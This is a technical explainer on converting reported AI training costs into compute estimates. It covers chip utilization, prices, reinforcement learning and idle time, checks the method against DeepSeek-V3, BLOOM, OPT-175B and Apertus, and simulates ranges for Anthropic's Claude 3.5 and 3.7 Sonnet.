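- **Communication.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the cost of exchanging results between chips at about 10 to 15 percent on 64 GPUs. It adds that placing a job on scattered machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two or three times slower.
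- **Waiting in line.** Developers often split a model into stages on different chips, and later stages have nothing to do until the earlier ones pass on their results. The same guide estimates 15 to 25 percent idle time with four stages.
- **Failures.** A broken chip or cable can stop the whole run, which then restarts from a saved copy and takes time to return to full speed.

Better software can raise a chip's utilization over time. Patel and Nishball found that BF16 utilization for a GPT-3-sized model on the same 128 H100s rose from 34 percent in January 2024 to 54 percent that December, purely because Nvidia's software improved. The utilization estimate should therefore be lower for a run from a chip's first year than for a later run.

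Even a perfectly organized run might not reach the chip's advertised peak. In *LLMQ* (2025), a single large matrix multiplication on an L40S, a smaller Nvidia chip, reached 270 trillion FLOP/s, compared with an advertised peak of 362 trillion. The same kind of test slightly exceeded the advertised peak on two gaming chips.

### Ranges and measurements

Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent utilization, according to Epoch AI. For H800s, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent, because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 39 and 23 percent, so choosing one range over the other changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7.

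Measurements from 2025 and 2026 vary even more. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports speeds for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives utilization for a pretraining run on B300s. The table combines these with the figures for Llama 3.1 405B from Patel and Nishball, who also quote Meta's result from 16,000 H100s.

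| Run or benchmark | Chip | Achieved speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's pretraining, BF16 | H100 | 405 | 41% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B, benchmark, BF16 | H100 | 534 | 54% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B, benchmark, FP8 | H100 | 851 | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark, FP8 | H100 | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | GB200 | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
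| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | GB300 | 1,233 | 49% | 25% |
| Beam, pretraining at steady speed | B300 | 473 | 21% | |
| Beam, pretraining including restarts | B300 | 405 | 18% | |

Benchmarks are short runs on well-tuned systems, so they probably show the utilization a developer could reach under favorable conditions. Meta divided the work similarly but used seven times as many chips, and its utilization was 41 percent, compared with 54 percent in the benchmark. It fell to 38 percent in a later stage that trained the model on much longer texts.

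Utilization also depends heavily on the model's design. On the same chip and in the same format, DeepSeek-V3 ran at less than half the speed of Llama. For a mixture-of-experts model trained in FP8 on H100s, about 20 percent of the FP8 peak is a better guess than 40 percent.

Utilization is hardest to guess for Blackwell chips. Including restarts, a B300 in the Beam run did about as much useful work per hour as an H100 in Meta's run, although its peak speed is more than twice as high. The GB300 benchmark reached three times the speed that the B300 achieved in the Beam run. Until more developers publish figures from real runs, a Blackwell estimate should allow for utilization of roughly 18 to 50 percent of the BF16 peak. Assuming 35 percent for the Beam run would have overestimated its compute by a factor of almost two.

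#### Recomputation and other differences in counting

Some reported utilization values are too high because they include calculations that the chip repeats to save memory. Training normally takes six operations per parameter for each token, and repeating the two from the forward pass raises the total to eight. If a developer counts all eight and reports 40 percent utilization, the conversion should use 30 percent. Figures from a chip's own activity counters are more likely to have this problem because the counters register every operation. The Beam report states that it excludes recomputation, and it is worth checking other reports for a similar statement.

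Papers also differ on whether to count the operations used for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the text. The Beam report leaves out most of these operations, which would have added about 2 percent to its total. *Format-Aware Fusion* includes them, and they make up 22 percent of the total for a model with 8 billion parameters. The share is usually smaller in larger models.

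### Paid hours when nothing is training

Utilization describes the chips while they train, but the bill also covers hours when they don't. Google Cloud uses the word "goodput" for the time that chips spend actively training instead of idling, for instance while engineers replace hardware or the system saves its progress. If the reported sum paid for idle hours, the second step of the conversion needs one more term:

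> FLOP = chip-hours × productive share × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

A cluster that trains at 35 percent utilization for 90 percent of the paid time has an effective utilization of 31.5 percent. Customers who reserve chips pay for the whole period, including any time the chips sit unused. In an AWS example, a customer reserves four servers for 48 hours and shuts them down an hour early, so the reservation charge covers 192 server-hours but the customer uses only 188.

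That loss is trivial, but it could be far larger in a bad month on a new cluster. Subtracting the loss is correct only if the utilization figure doesn't already include it. Beam's 18 percent includes the slow period after each restart, but not the time when no training steps ran. A developer that calculated its cost from the hours of the run itself, as DeepSeek did, may have left out idle time, in which case there is nothing to subtract.

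### Reinforcement learning

Much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating the answers that training then rewards. A model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. The calculation takes only about two operations per parameter, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. It may look fully busy to its operators while performing few useful operations.

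A dollar therefore buys fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, but nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how many fewer. Denain and Wu give two ranges, 5 to 20 percent in the text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Their geometric midpoints are 10 and about 3 percent. The appendix describes the simulation in more detail, which is a slight reason to think the calculation used the lower range. Neither range comes from measured runs, so it is best to try both.

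If reinforcement learning took a large share of the money, split the sum before converting it. Take the earlier example of a $10 million run on H100s at $2 per chip-hour, and suppose that half the money went on reinforcement learning. Each half buys 2.5 million chip-hours:

> Pretraining: 2.5 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 3.1e24 FLOP
>
> Reinforcement learning: 2.5 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.10 ≈ 0.9e24 FLOP

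The total is 4.0e24 FLOP, compared with 6.2e24 if you assume 35 percent utilization throughout. If you use the appendix's midpoint for the second half, the total is 3.4e24.

Reinforcement learning's share of the money affects the total more than its utilization does. In this example, raising the utilization from 1 to 20 percent only raises the total from 3.2e24 to 4.9e24 operations, because pretraining supplies most of them. If reinforcement learning took 90 percent of the money, the total at 10 percent utilization would be 2.2e24. For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning work added only about 5 percent to the chip-hours, so splitting the cost between pretraining and reinforcement learning would hardly change the estimate.

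Check whether a stated share refers to money or to operations. "Half of our training compute went on reinforcement learning" could mean half the chip-hours, as in the example, or half the FLOP. In the second case, reinforcement learning took well over half the time, and you need the average utilization for the whole run:

> average utilization = 1 ÷ (RL share of FLOP ÷ RL utilization + remaining share ÷ pretraining utilization)

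If reinforcement learning uses half the FLOP at 10 percent utilization and the rest of training runs at 35 percent, the average utilization is 15.6 percent. $10 million then buys 2.8e24 FLOP instead of 4.0e24, and reinforcement learning accounts for 78 percent of the cost.

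## Testing the conversion on models whose compute is known

Testing the conversion's accuracy requires models with a published cost and enough published detail to calculate their compute independently. Few such models exist, and they come from developers that release their models openly. Each test below estimates compute from the published cost, using ordinary assumptions about price and utilization, and compares the estimate with the compute calculated from the model's size and training data.

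### The parameter-and-token formula

The count uses the formula from the first section, where a model's active parameters are the ones it uses on a given token:

> training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that process the token. Two more calculate how to adjust the parameter, and the other two pass the error back to the previous layer.

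The formula ignores attention and a few smaller calculations, so it usually underestimates compute slightly. For Llama 3.1 405B, its result is 6 percent below the detailed count by Erben and colleagues, although it matches Meta's own figure in Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*. For Apertus 70B, an open model trained at the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS, the formula gives 6.3e24 FLOP. The developers' own estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74e24 FLOP, 7 percent higher. Errors this small hardly matter when checking an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two.

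### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's training cost as $5.576 million. For a blind estimate, take the ranges that Denain and Wu use for H800s, which are $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15 to 35 percent utilization:

> Low: $5.576 million ÷ $3.00 = 1.86 million chip-hours
>
> 1.86 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.15 ≈ 1.0e24 FLOP
>
> High: $5.576 million ÷ $1.50 = 3.72 million chip-hours
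>
> 3.72 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 4.6e24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters (out of 671 billion) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the counted compute is 3.3e24 FLOP. The range estimated from the reported cost contains this figure, but its geometric midpoint, 2.1e24 FLOP, is about a third too low.

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours, which implies a utilization of 33 percent of the H800's BF16 peak. The model trained mostly in FP8, and its utilization is only about 17 percent of the FP8 peak. An analyst who doubled the peak speed to account for FP8 but didn't lower the utilization would have doubled both ends of the range, to 2.0e24 and 9.3e24.

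DeepSeek later reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, at a measured speed of 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The formula gives 342 trillion for the same number of tokens, mainly because DeepSeek's figure includes attention. At the measured speed, pretraining alone would take about 3.7e24 FLOP, so the formula is about 11 percent low here. DeepSeek also reports 432 trillion, which includes attention between each token and later ones, calculations the model doesn't need. Pretraining therefore ran at 35, 39 or 44 percent of the BF16 peak, depending on which attention calculations are counted.

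#### How much this test proves

This test checks the utilization range quite well, but it can't show whether $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour was the right price range for a real bill, because DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million from chip-hours at an assumed $2 each, as it did for R1. The chip-hours may be partly calculated too. DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the 2.664 million hours it reports for pretraining. This suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a steady speed by the number of tokens, which would leave out interruptions. There may have been few interruptions, since DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

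A calculation in the other direction, from compute to cost, shows how much the price per chip-hour matters. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3's design to predict 2.9e24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, both close to the figures above. But it predicts a cost of only $2.9 million, about half of what DeepSeek reported. Almost all of the difference comes from its assumed price of roughly $1.16 per chip-hour. Dividing DeepSeek's $5.576 million by that price would give 4.8 million chip-hours, 1.7 times the actual number.

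#### What the $5.576 million left out

DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Many headlines still described it as the cost of creating the model, as SemiAnalysis complained.

Some of the omitted work is publicly documented. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes testing each new technique on small models, doing a little tuning at large scale, and then combining everything in one full training run. The FP8 tests used models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the cost table doesn't list that model's training.

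These omissions make it easier to estimate the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, because the whole reported sum was spent on that run and the share in the formula is therefore 1. They matter a lot, however, for estimating what it would cost to build a rival model.

### BLOOM

BLOOM is a harder test because its published cost covers a whole project. Cottier and colleagues give this as $3 million, including experiments. The model's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), estimates that the final run produced about 37 percent of the project's carbon emissions, and its share of the energy was about the same. With A100s at $1.50 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilization, the conversion gives:

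> Whole sum: $3 million ÷ $1.50 = 2 million chip-hours ≈ 7.9e23 FLOP
>
> Final run: $3 million × 0.37 ÷ $1.50 = 740,000 chip-hours ≈ 2.9e23 FLOP

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which works out to 3.9e23 FLOP. Converting the whole reported cost gives twice that. Converting only the final run's share of the cost gives an estimate that is 25 percent too low.

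An outsider usually wouldn't know the 37 percent. Dividing by the development multiplier of 2.2 would have given 3.6e23, which is even closer, but this isn't an independent test because BLOOM was one of the cases used to derive the multiplier. Assuming that the final run took a tenth of development spending, as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, would have given an estimate five times too low. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* also notes that research can take ten times as many resources as the final model. A share taken from a company with many research projects can be badly wrong for a group that set out to train one model.

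#### The price of a public supercomputer

BLOOM's paper reports 1,082,990 chip-hours for the final run. (Cottier and colleagues give 1,161,261. The team kept 32 spare chips alongside the 384 in use, which might explain the difference.) If the final run accounted for $1.11 million, the price was about $1.03 per chip-hour, well below the $1.50 used in the estimate. BLOOM trained on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government, so a commercial rental price was probably the wrong choice.

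The implied price is between a large owner's cost of $0.69 per A100-hour and the $1.50 that cloud customers typically paid. It is also close to the price at Komondor, a Hungarian supercomputer, which charges €1.115 per A100-hour according to *Made in Hungary* (2026). For a model trained on a public machine, that machine's price list, if available, is a better source than a cloud price.

The $3 million is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues quote BLOOM's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which gives the cost, again including experiments, as the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing. Taking 37 percent of that range and converting it at $1.50 gives a range of 1.9e23 to 4.8e23 FLOP, which includes the counted compute.

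#### Why BLOOM's reported chip speed is too high

The BLOOM team reported 156 trillion FLOP/s per chip in its fastest configuration, half of the A100's peak. But dividing the counted compute by the chip-hours gives an average of 99 trillion FLOP/s, or 32 percent utilization.

Recomputation probably explains most of the gap. If the reported speed counts eight operations per parameter for each token instead of the necessary six, the useful speed is only 117 trillion. The rest could come from slower configurations and from interruptions. According to the paper, software and disk problems stopped the run for 5 to 10 hours at a time.

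Cottier and colleagues quote a similar speed, 150 trillion FLOP per second per chip, which they describe as 48 percent model FLOP utilization. Multiplying that speed by their chip-hours gives 6.3e23 FLOP, about 60 percent more than the count.

Assuming 50 percent utilization in the blind estimate would have given a more accurate estimate, 4.2e23. The utilization and price would both have been too high, but the two errors would have nearly canceled. A close match on one model is therefore weak evidence that each assumption was right.

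### OPT-175B

Meta's OPT-175B seems to offer a simple test. Cottier and colleagues report that it trained for 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. At $1.50 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilization, that buys 1.3 million chip-hours and 5.2e23 FLOP. The model has 175 billion parameters, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a training schedule of 300 billion tokens, so the compute calculated from parameters and tokens is 3.2e23 FLOP. The cost-based estimate is about 1.7 times that figure.

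Both numbers behind the $1.98 million need qualification, though. The $2,500 comes from the team's logbook, which the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote: "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." This was a rounded figure in a warning to colleagues, not an amount taken from an invoice.

The 793.5 hours were probably calculated from the training compute, which would make converting the dollars back to FLOP circular. According to *OPT 175B*, a technical page about the model, Meta reported 4.30e23 FLOP. Dividing that by 1,024 chips running at 147 trillion FLOP/s gives 793.5 hours, which matches to the decimal. The 4.30e23 also appears to include recomputation, since eight operations per parameter for each token would give 4.2e23.

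Cottier and colleagues already had the chip-hours, so their cost estimates test only the price they assumed per chip-hour. A rate of $2,500 an hour for 1,024 chips is $2.44 per chip-hour. Their rental estimate was $1.5 million, about 25 percent below the $1.98 million, and their ownership estimate was $0.7 million, 65 percent below. They suggest that the cluster cost more per hour than they assumed, or that the logbook's figure was too high. The first explanation is plausible, because Meta trained the model on Microsoft's cloud and the course notes describe an allocation of 1,024 chips for three months. A customer who rents for three months might well pay more than Azure's three-year price of $1.36, though less than the pay-as-you-go price of $3.40.

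#### Three costs for the same model

OPT-175B better shows how interruptions affect a cost figure. The run took 56 or 63 days, depending on the account, but only 793.5 hours (33 days) of that was spent training. According to *OPT 175B*, the system was training for 52 to 59 percent of the time. Hardware failures caused much of the lost time. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts and estimate more than 70 automatic ones, and they removed over 100 machines from the cluster during the two months.

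At $2,500 an hour, an executive could truthfully have given any of three costs:

| What the cost covers | Cost | FLOP estimate ÷ counted compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at the reported training speed | $1.98 million | 1.7 |
| The whole run, including interruptions | $3.4–3.8 million | 2.8–3.1 |
| The three-month allocation of chips | $5.5 million | 4.6 |

All three figures cover computing for one project, with no salaries, data or hardware purchases. An analyst who excluded those costs could still be wrong by a factor of more than four.

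### More recent open models

Developers of recent models often publish chip-hours without a cost, or calculate a cost from the chip-hours as DeepSeek did. *Made in Hungary* estimates the costs of several Hungarian language models this way. Racka-4B used 18,386 A100-hours, which comes to €20,500 at Komondor's price, and PULI Trio Q Base used 8,845, or €9,862. These costs can't test the choice of price because they were calculated from an assumed price. ChatPULI's developers reported its hardware and training settings but not its training time or cost.

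Apertus has no dollar figure, but it is large and recent enough to be a useful test of the second step, from chip-hours to FLOP. Its main run took about 6 million hours on Grace-Hopper chips, whose GPU has about the same peak speed as an H100. At 35 percent utilization:

> 6 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 7.5e24 FLOP

That is 19 percent above the 6.3e24 from the formula. The true utilization was about 29 percent.

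However, the 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime, loading the model and early performance problems. The developers estimate that, with everything set up, a realistic run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, nearly 50 percent more. Converting the cost of those hours at the correct price and 35 percent utilization would give 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This would put Apertus above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although its actual compute is about a third below the threshold by either count.

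### How large the errors are

Utilization is fairly easy to guess for these models. The counted compute and reported chip-hours imply a utilization of 33 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 32 percent for BLOOM, 35 percent for OPT-175B and 29 percent for Apertus. These figures are close even though the models used different chips and number formats, and DeepSeek-V3 has a very different design from the others.

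Including interruptions can lower utilization a lot. Over the whole run, OPT-175B's utilization falls to between 18 and 20 percent, and Apertus would reach 20 percent on the 90-day plan. BLOOM averaged 32 percent, and its reported chip-hours probably already include interruptions, because they are more than 384 chips could provide in the three and a half months that it trained. If a cost covers everything from the start of a run to the end, it is worth calculating the estimate at 20 percent utilization as well as 35.

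The table compares the estimates with the counted compute. DeepSeek-V3's estimate is the midpoint of its range, and the others use 35 percent utilization.

| Model | What the estimate starts from | Estimated FLOP | Counted FLOP | Estimate ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.576 million, final run | 2.1e24 | 3.3e24 | 0.65 |
| BLOOM | $1.11 million, final run's share | 2.9e23 | 3.9e23 | 0.75 |
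| BLOOM | $3 million, whole project | 7.9e23 | 3.9e23 | 2.0 |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million, training hours | 5.2e23 | 3.2e23 | 1.7 |
| OPT-175B | $3.4–3.8 million, whole run | 8.8–9.9e23 | 3.2e23 | 2.8–3.1 |
| Apertus | 6 million chip-hours, main run | 7.5e24 | 6.3e24 | 1.2 |
| Apertus | 8.8 million chip-hours, 90-day plan | 1.1e25 | 6.3e24 | 1.7 |

When the reported cost covers only the hours of the final run, the compute estimate is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, in either direction. When the cost also includes experiments or interruptions and the analyst doesn't correct for them, the estimate is two to three times too high.

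A factor of 1.5 from three models is rough, and it is probably too optimistic for a closed model. The chip was known in every test. The amount spent on the final run was also known, except for BLOOM, where the developers published the final run's share. The assumptions weren't fully blind either, because Denain and Wu chose their ranges more than a year after DeepSeek published its figures.

Developers that publish their costs may also be unusual. DeepSeek presented its low cost as an achievement, and a team whose run went badly has less reason to publish a figure, though Meta's logbook is an exception. None of the three final runs with a dollar figure cost more than $6 million, even at the price DeepSeek assumed. A closed developer's run may cost tens or hundreds of times as much, use a larger cluster with more parts that can fail, and have a price that only the developer and its supplier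 know.

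## Turning a vague remark into a range: Anthropic's figures for Claude

DeepSeek gave its training cost to four significant figures. Closed developers usually disclose much less. When the only evidence is a phrase like "a few tens of millions", you have to estimate the total cost as well as the price and the utilization. Anthropic has described the cost of two Claude models in roughly those words.

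In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "a mid-sized model that cost a few $10M's to train" and declined to give an exact number.

### What the money covered, and when

Amodei was answering the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He compared Sonnet's cost with that $6 million, and in a footnote he distinguished the cost of training one model from the overall cost of R&D, which he called much higher. His figure for Sonnet therefore seems to cover one model's training, and the share in the formula is close to 1. He didn't mention interruptions or failed attempts, so some of the money may have paid for those.

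He also denies a rumor that a larger or more expensive model was involved in Sonnet's training. If Anthropic had trained Sonnet on the output of a larger model, that model's compute would be missing from the figure. A model of similar size could still have generated some of the training data.

The essay dates the training to 9 to 12 months before it was published, or roughly late January to April 2024. These dates help an analyst choose the right price and establish which model Amodei meant. He puts Sonnet's release 15 months after GPT-4's, in June 2024, but TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train* gives fall 2024, when Anthropic released an updated version under the same name. An analyst who counted back from the fall release would use prices from several months too late.

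### From "a few $10M's" to an interval

Read literally, the phrase could mean anything from $20 million to $90 million. Above that, most people would say "about $100 million".

Another passage in the essay narrows the range. Amodei thinks the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so by the time DeepSeek-V3 came out, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less than Sonnet did. He judges DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two. Ordinary progress would therefore make it about eight times cheaper than American models from a year before, and he concludes that DeepSeek is "on-trend at best and probably not even that". If so, Sonnet cost at most eight times DeepSeek's $6 million, or $48 million.

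The $48 million limit comes from rounded numbers, and Amodei had a reason to make Sonnet sound cheap, since he was arguing that DeepSeek's savings were nothing unusual. It seems fair to allow a slightly higher cost, so the calculations below use $20 million to $60 million as a 90 percent interval. The lower end also fits his remark that DeepSeek's model cost "a good deal less", since a $12 million Sonnet would have cost only twice as much as DeepSeek's model.

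### Setting every input to its extreme

The quickest way to get a range is to convert with low settings and then with high ones, as in the test on DeepSeek-V3. Suppose an analyst takes $40 million at $4 per H100-hour with 30 percent utilization in BF16, then $80 million at $2 with 50 percent utilization in FP8:

> Low: $40 million ÷ $4 = 10 million chip-hours
>
> 10 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.30 ≈ 1.1e25 FLOP
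>
> High: $80 million ÷ $2 = 40 million chip-hours
>
> 40 million × 3,600 × 1,979 trillion × 0.50 ≈ 1.4e26 FLOP

The top of the range is 13 times the bottom, and some of the settings are hard to defend. The $4 price is well above typical one-year contract prices of the time, and 50 percent of the FP8 peak is higher than Llama 3.1 405B reached even in a well-tuned benchmark. Forty million dollars isn't a low reading of "a few $10M's", though the high price offsets this at the bottom of the range.

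Better settings would help, but the method would still wrongly assume that every input is at its worst value at the same time, and in the same direction.

### Simulating the range

A simulation avoids this by letting the inputs vary separately. You give each input a range and a distribution. A computer then draws one value for each input, does the conversion, and repeats this thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results bound the 90 percent interval.

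These are reasonable inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Input | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $60 million | Amodei's wording and his comparison with DeepSeek |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.75 | $3.50 | Contract prices in 2023 and early 2024, with room for a large customer's discount |
| Utilization, BF16 | 20% | 50% | From a run with long interruptions to one near benchmark speed |

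Each input has a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that you multiply. Its values are always positive, and they are as likely to fall below half the median as above double it. One draw might be a training cost of $28 million, a price of $2.90 per GPU-hour and 41 percent utilization, which gives 1.4e25 FLOP. Over many draws, the median is 1.6e25 FLOP and the 90 percent interval runs from 7.1e24 to 3.5e25. About 83 percent of draws are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and this share is often more useful than the interval.

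The median corresponds to 14 million chip-hours, or about 6,500 H100s for 90 days. That would fit into the three-month window that Amodei gives.

If all the inputs are log-normal and independent, you don't need a computer. Call the 95th percentile divided by the 5th the spread of an input. The spread of the result is then:

> ln(spread of result) = √[ln(spread 1)² + ln(spread 2)² + ln(spread 3)²]

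Here the spreads are 3 for cost, 2 for price and 2.5 for utilization, and the result has a spread of 4.9. Simulation is needed when an input's distribution has a less convenient shape. For example, Anthropic might have trained Sonnet in FP8, which would raise the FLOP estimate by a factor of about 1.5. If we give this a one-in-five chance, the interval becomes 7.4e24 to 4.0e25 FLOP.

#### Which input matters most

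To find out, fix one input at its midpoint and see how much the interval shrinks.

| Input fixed at its midpoint | 90% interval (FLOP) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1e24 to 3.5e25 | 4.9 |
| Price | 7.7e24 to 3.2e25 | 4.2 |
| Utilization | 8.2e24 to 3.0e25 | 3.7 |
| Cost | 8.9e24 to 2.8e25 | 3.2 |

The vague dollar figure adds the most uncertainty to the estimate, so the best use of an hour is probably to reread the executive's surrounding remarks. Reading the figure literally as $20 million to $90 million would give an interval of 7.5e24 to 5.0e25 FLOP, a factor of 6.6. Amodei's comparison with DeepSeek narrows that to a factor of 4.9, a bigger improvement than learning the exact price would then add.

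#### Why the extremes give too wide a range

Using the low and high ends of the same three inputs gives a range of 4.1e24 to 6.1e25 FLOP, a factor of 15. The low figure assumes the cost is at its 5th percentile, the price at its 95th and the utilization at its 5th. The chance that all three are at least that unfavorable is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. About 99.5 percent of the simulated results fall within this range, so calling it a 90 percent interval overstates the uncertainty.

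The problem gets worse with more inputs. If six inputs each have a spread of 2, the extremes differ by a factor of 64, while the simulated interval has a spread of only 5.5.

#### When inputs move together

All of this assumes that the inputs are independent, which is rarely quite true. For example, faster connections between chips raise both price and utilization. If they explain most of the variation in price, the more expensive hours also tend to be more productive, and the two effects partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between price and utilization (on a log scale), the interval narrows to 7.9e24–3.1e25 FLOP.

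The correlation could also be negative, since an experienced developer with a huge budget may both bargain for low prices and run its chips well. A correlation of −0.5 widens the interval to between 6.5e24 and 3.8e25. Combining the extreme values of the inputs gives the right interval only when the inputs are perfectly correlated, all in the direction that makes their errors compound.

Neither correlation has much effect here. Correlation matters more when you add up several training runs by the same company, as Denain and Wu did, because drawing a separate price for each run would let the high and low prices average out.

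### What the simulation leaves out

A simulated interval covers only the uncertainty you put into it. This one extends a factor of 2.2 either side of the median, which is suspiciously narrow. Epoch AI sorts the estimates in its database into three confidence levels, whose 90 percent intervals extend by factors of 3, 10 and 31 in each direction. The factor of 3 is for models with well-documented training, where at most something like the utilization is a guess, whereas nearly every input to the Sonnet estimate is a guess.

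The uncertainty missing from the simulation is mostly about what Amodei's figure covers. It might include failed runs, or leave out some post-training. Widening the interval to a factor of 3 in each direction, or about 5e24 to 5e25 FLOP, is a crude way to allow for this, but it is better than reporting the simulation's output unchanged.

The choice of chip is also a guess. Anthropic trains on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, so the H100 price stands in for a mixture that only Anthropic and its suppliers know. According to capefearadvisors, Anthropic's two largest computing deals are for up to a million TPUs from Google and for Trainium chips from Amazon, the latter reported at close to $100 billion. Both deals came after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they don't show which chips Anthropic used to train it.

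You can test how much the choice of chip matters by trying another one. At Google's 2024 list price for the TPU v5p, a dollar bought 8.7e17 FLOP at peak speed, compared with 1.4e18 for an H100 at the midpoint price of $2.47. If Anthropic paid that list price and achieved the same utilization, the median estimate falls from 1.6e25 to 9.6e24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. A discount of about 40 percent would cancel the difference. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so some discount is likely.

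### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 10^26 ceiling

Anthropic's other cost statement came in a correction. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic then contacted him, and he added a note saying the company had told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, though future models would be much bigger.

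Willison (2025) reproduced the note on March 2. TechCrunch also reported it, but Anthropic had not replied to its request for confirmation by publication. Both rely on Mollick, who quoted an unnamed person at Anthropic, so the statement still has only one source.

There is no comparison with DeepSeek to narrow the cost this time, so the estimate uses the literal range of $20 million to $90 million. A suitable price range is $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, a model trained in 2024. With utilization again at 20 to 50 percent, the median is 2.3e25 FLOP and the 90 percent interval is 8.7e24 to 5.8e25 FLOP.

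Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reason step by step, so the compute estimate may depend on how much of the sum paid for reinforcement learning. A month before the model's release, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. If Anthropic also spent little on it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the low hardware utilization of reinforcement learning hardly affects the estimate.

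The second half of Anthropic's statement gives a ceiling. If it means "below 10^26 FLOP", you can discard every draw above that number, but this removes only about 1 draw in 200 and changes the median by less than 1 percent, because the cost had already made such a large run unlikely. Even with $90 million to spend at $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic would have needed 62 percent of the H100's BF16 peak to reach 10^26 FLOP, which only an FP8 run could plausibly achieve.

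The ceiling is more useful to an analyst who relies on extreme values. In the earlier example, it would lower the top of the range from 1.4e26 to 1.0e26.

The ceiling can't confirm the middle of a range, though. Models trained with 1e25, 3e25 or 9e25 FLOP would all fall below it, as nearly every model did in early 2025. The first model above 1e26 in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, which came out that same month. The cost and the ceiling also came from the same person in the same message, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for either.

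### How Epoch AI used the two remarks

Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are nearly identical, but it used a different method for each. It based its Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP on the cost remark. That estimate is close to the geometric midpoint of Epoch AI's range, 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, and the top of the range matches Anthropic's ceiling. The simulated median of 2.3e25 is about a third lower than Epoch AI's estimate, which is well within the uncertainty of either figure.

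For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated 3.6e25 FLOP from test scores and only quotes Amodei's remark alongside. The two methods share no inputs, so the test-score estimate is a useful check on the cost-based one. It is 2.3 times the median of 1.6e25 simulated from the cost, and the test-score method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the two estimates are compatible. Together they suggest that the true number is in the upper half of the simulated interval. Giving the cost-based estimate twice as much weight as the test-score estimate gives a combined estimate of about 2.1e25.

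Any error in these figures can carry over into estimates for later models. In its entry for Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI starts from the view that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took around 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, and reasons that a larger and newer model probably took between 5e25 and 2e26. It lists 1.5e26 for Opus 4 and 5.0e25 for Claude Sonnet 4, and labels both figures speculative.

### Remarks about classes of models, and about the future

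Amodei has also given much larger figures, but without naming the models. In a 2024 podcast reported in ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?*, he said many models then cost $100 million to train and some "in training today" cost closer to $1 billion. In an interview later that year, he guessed that training runs cost around $1 billion, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

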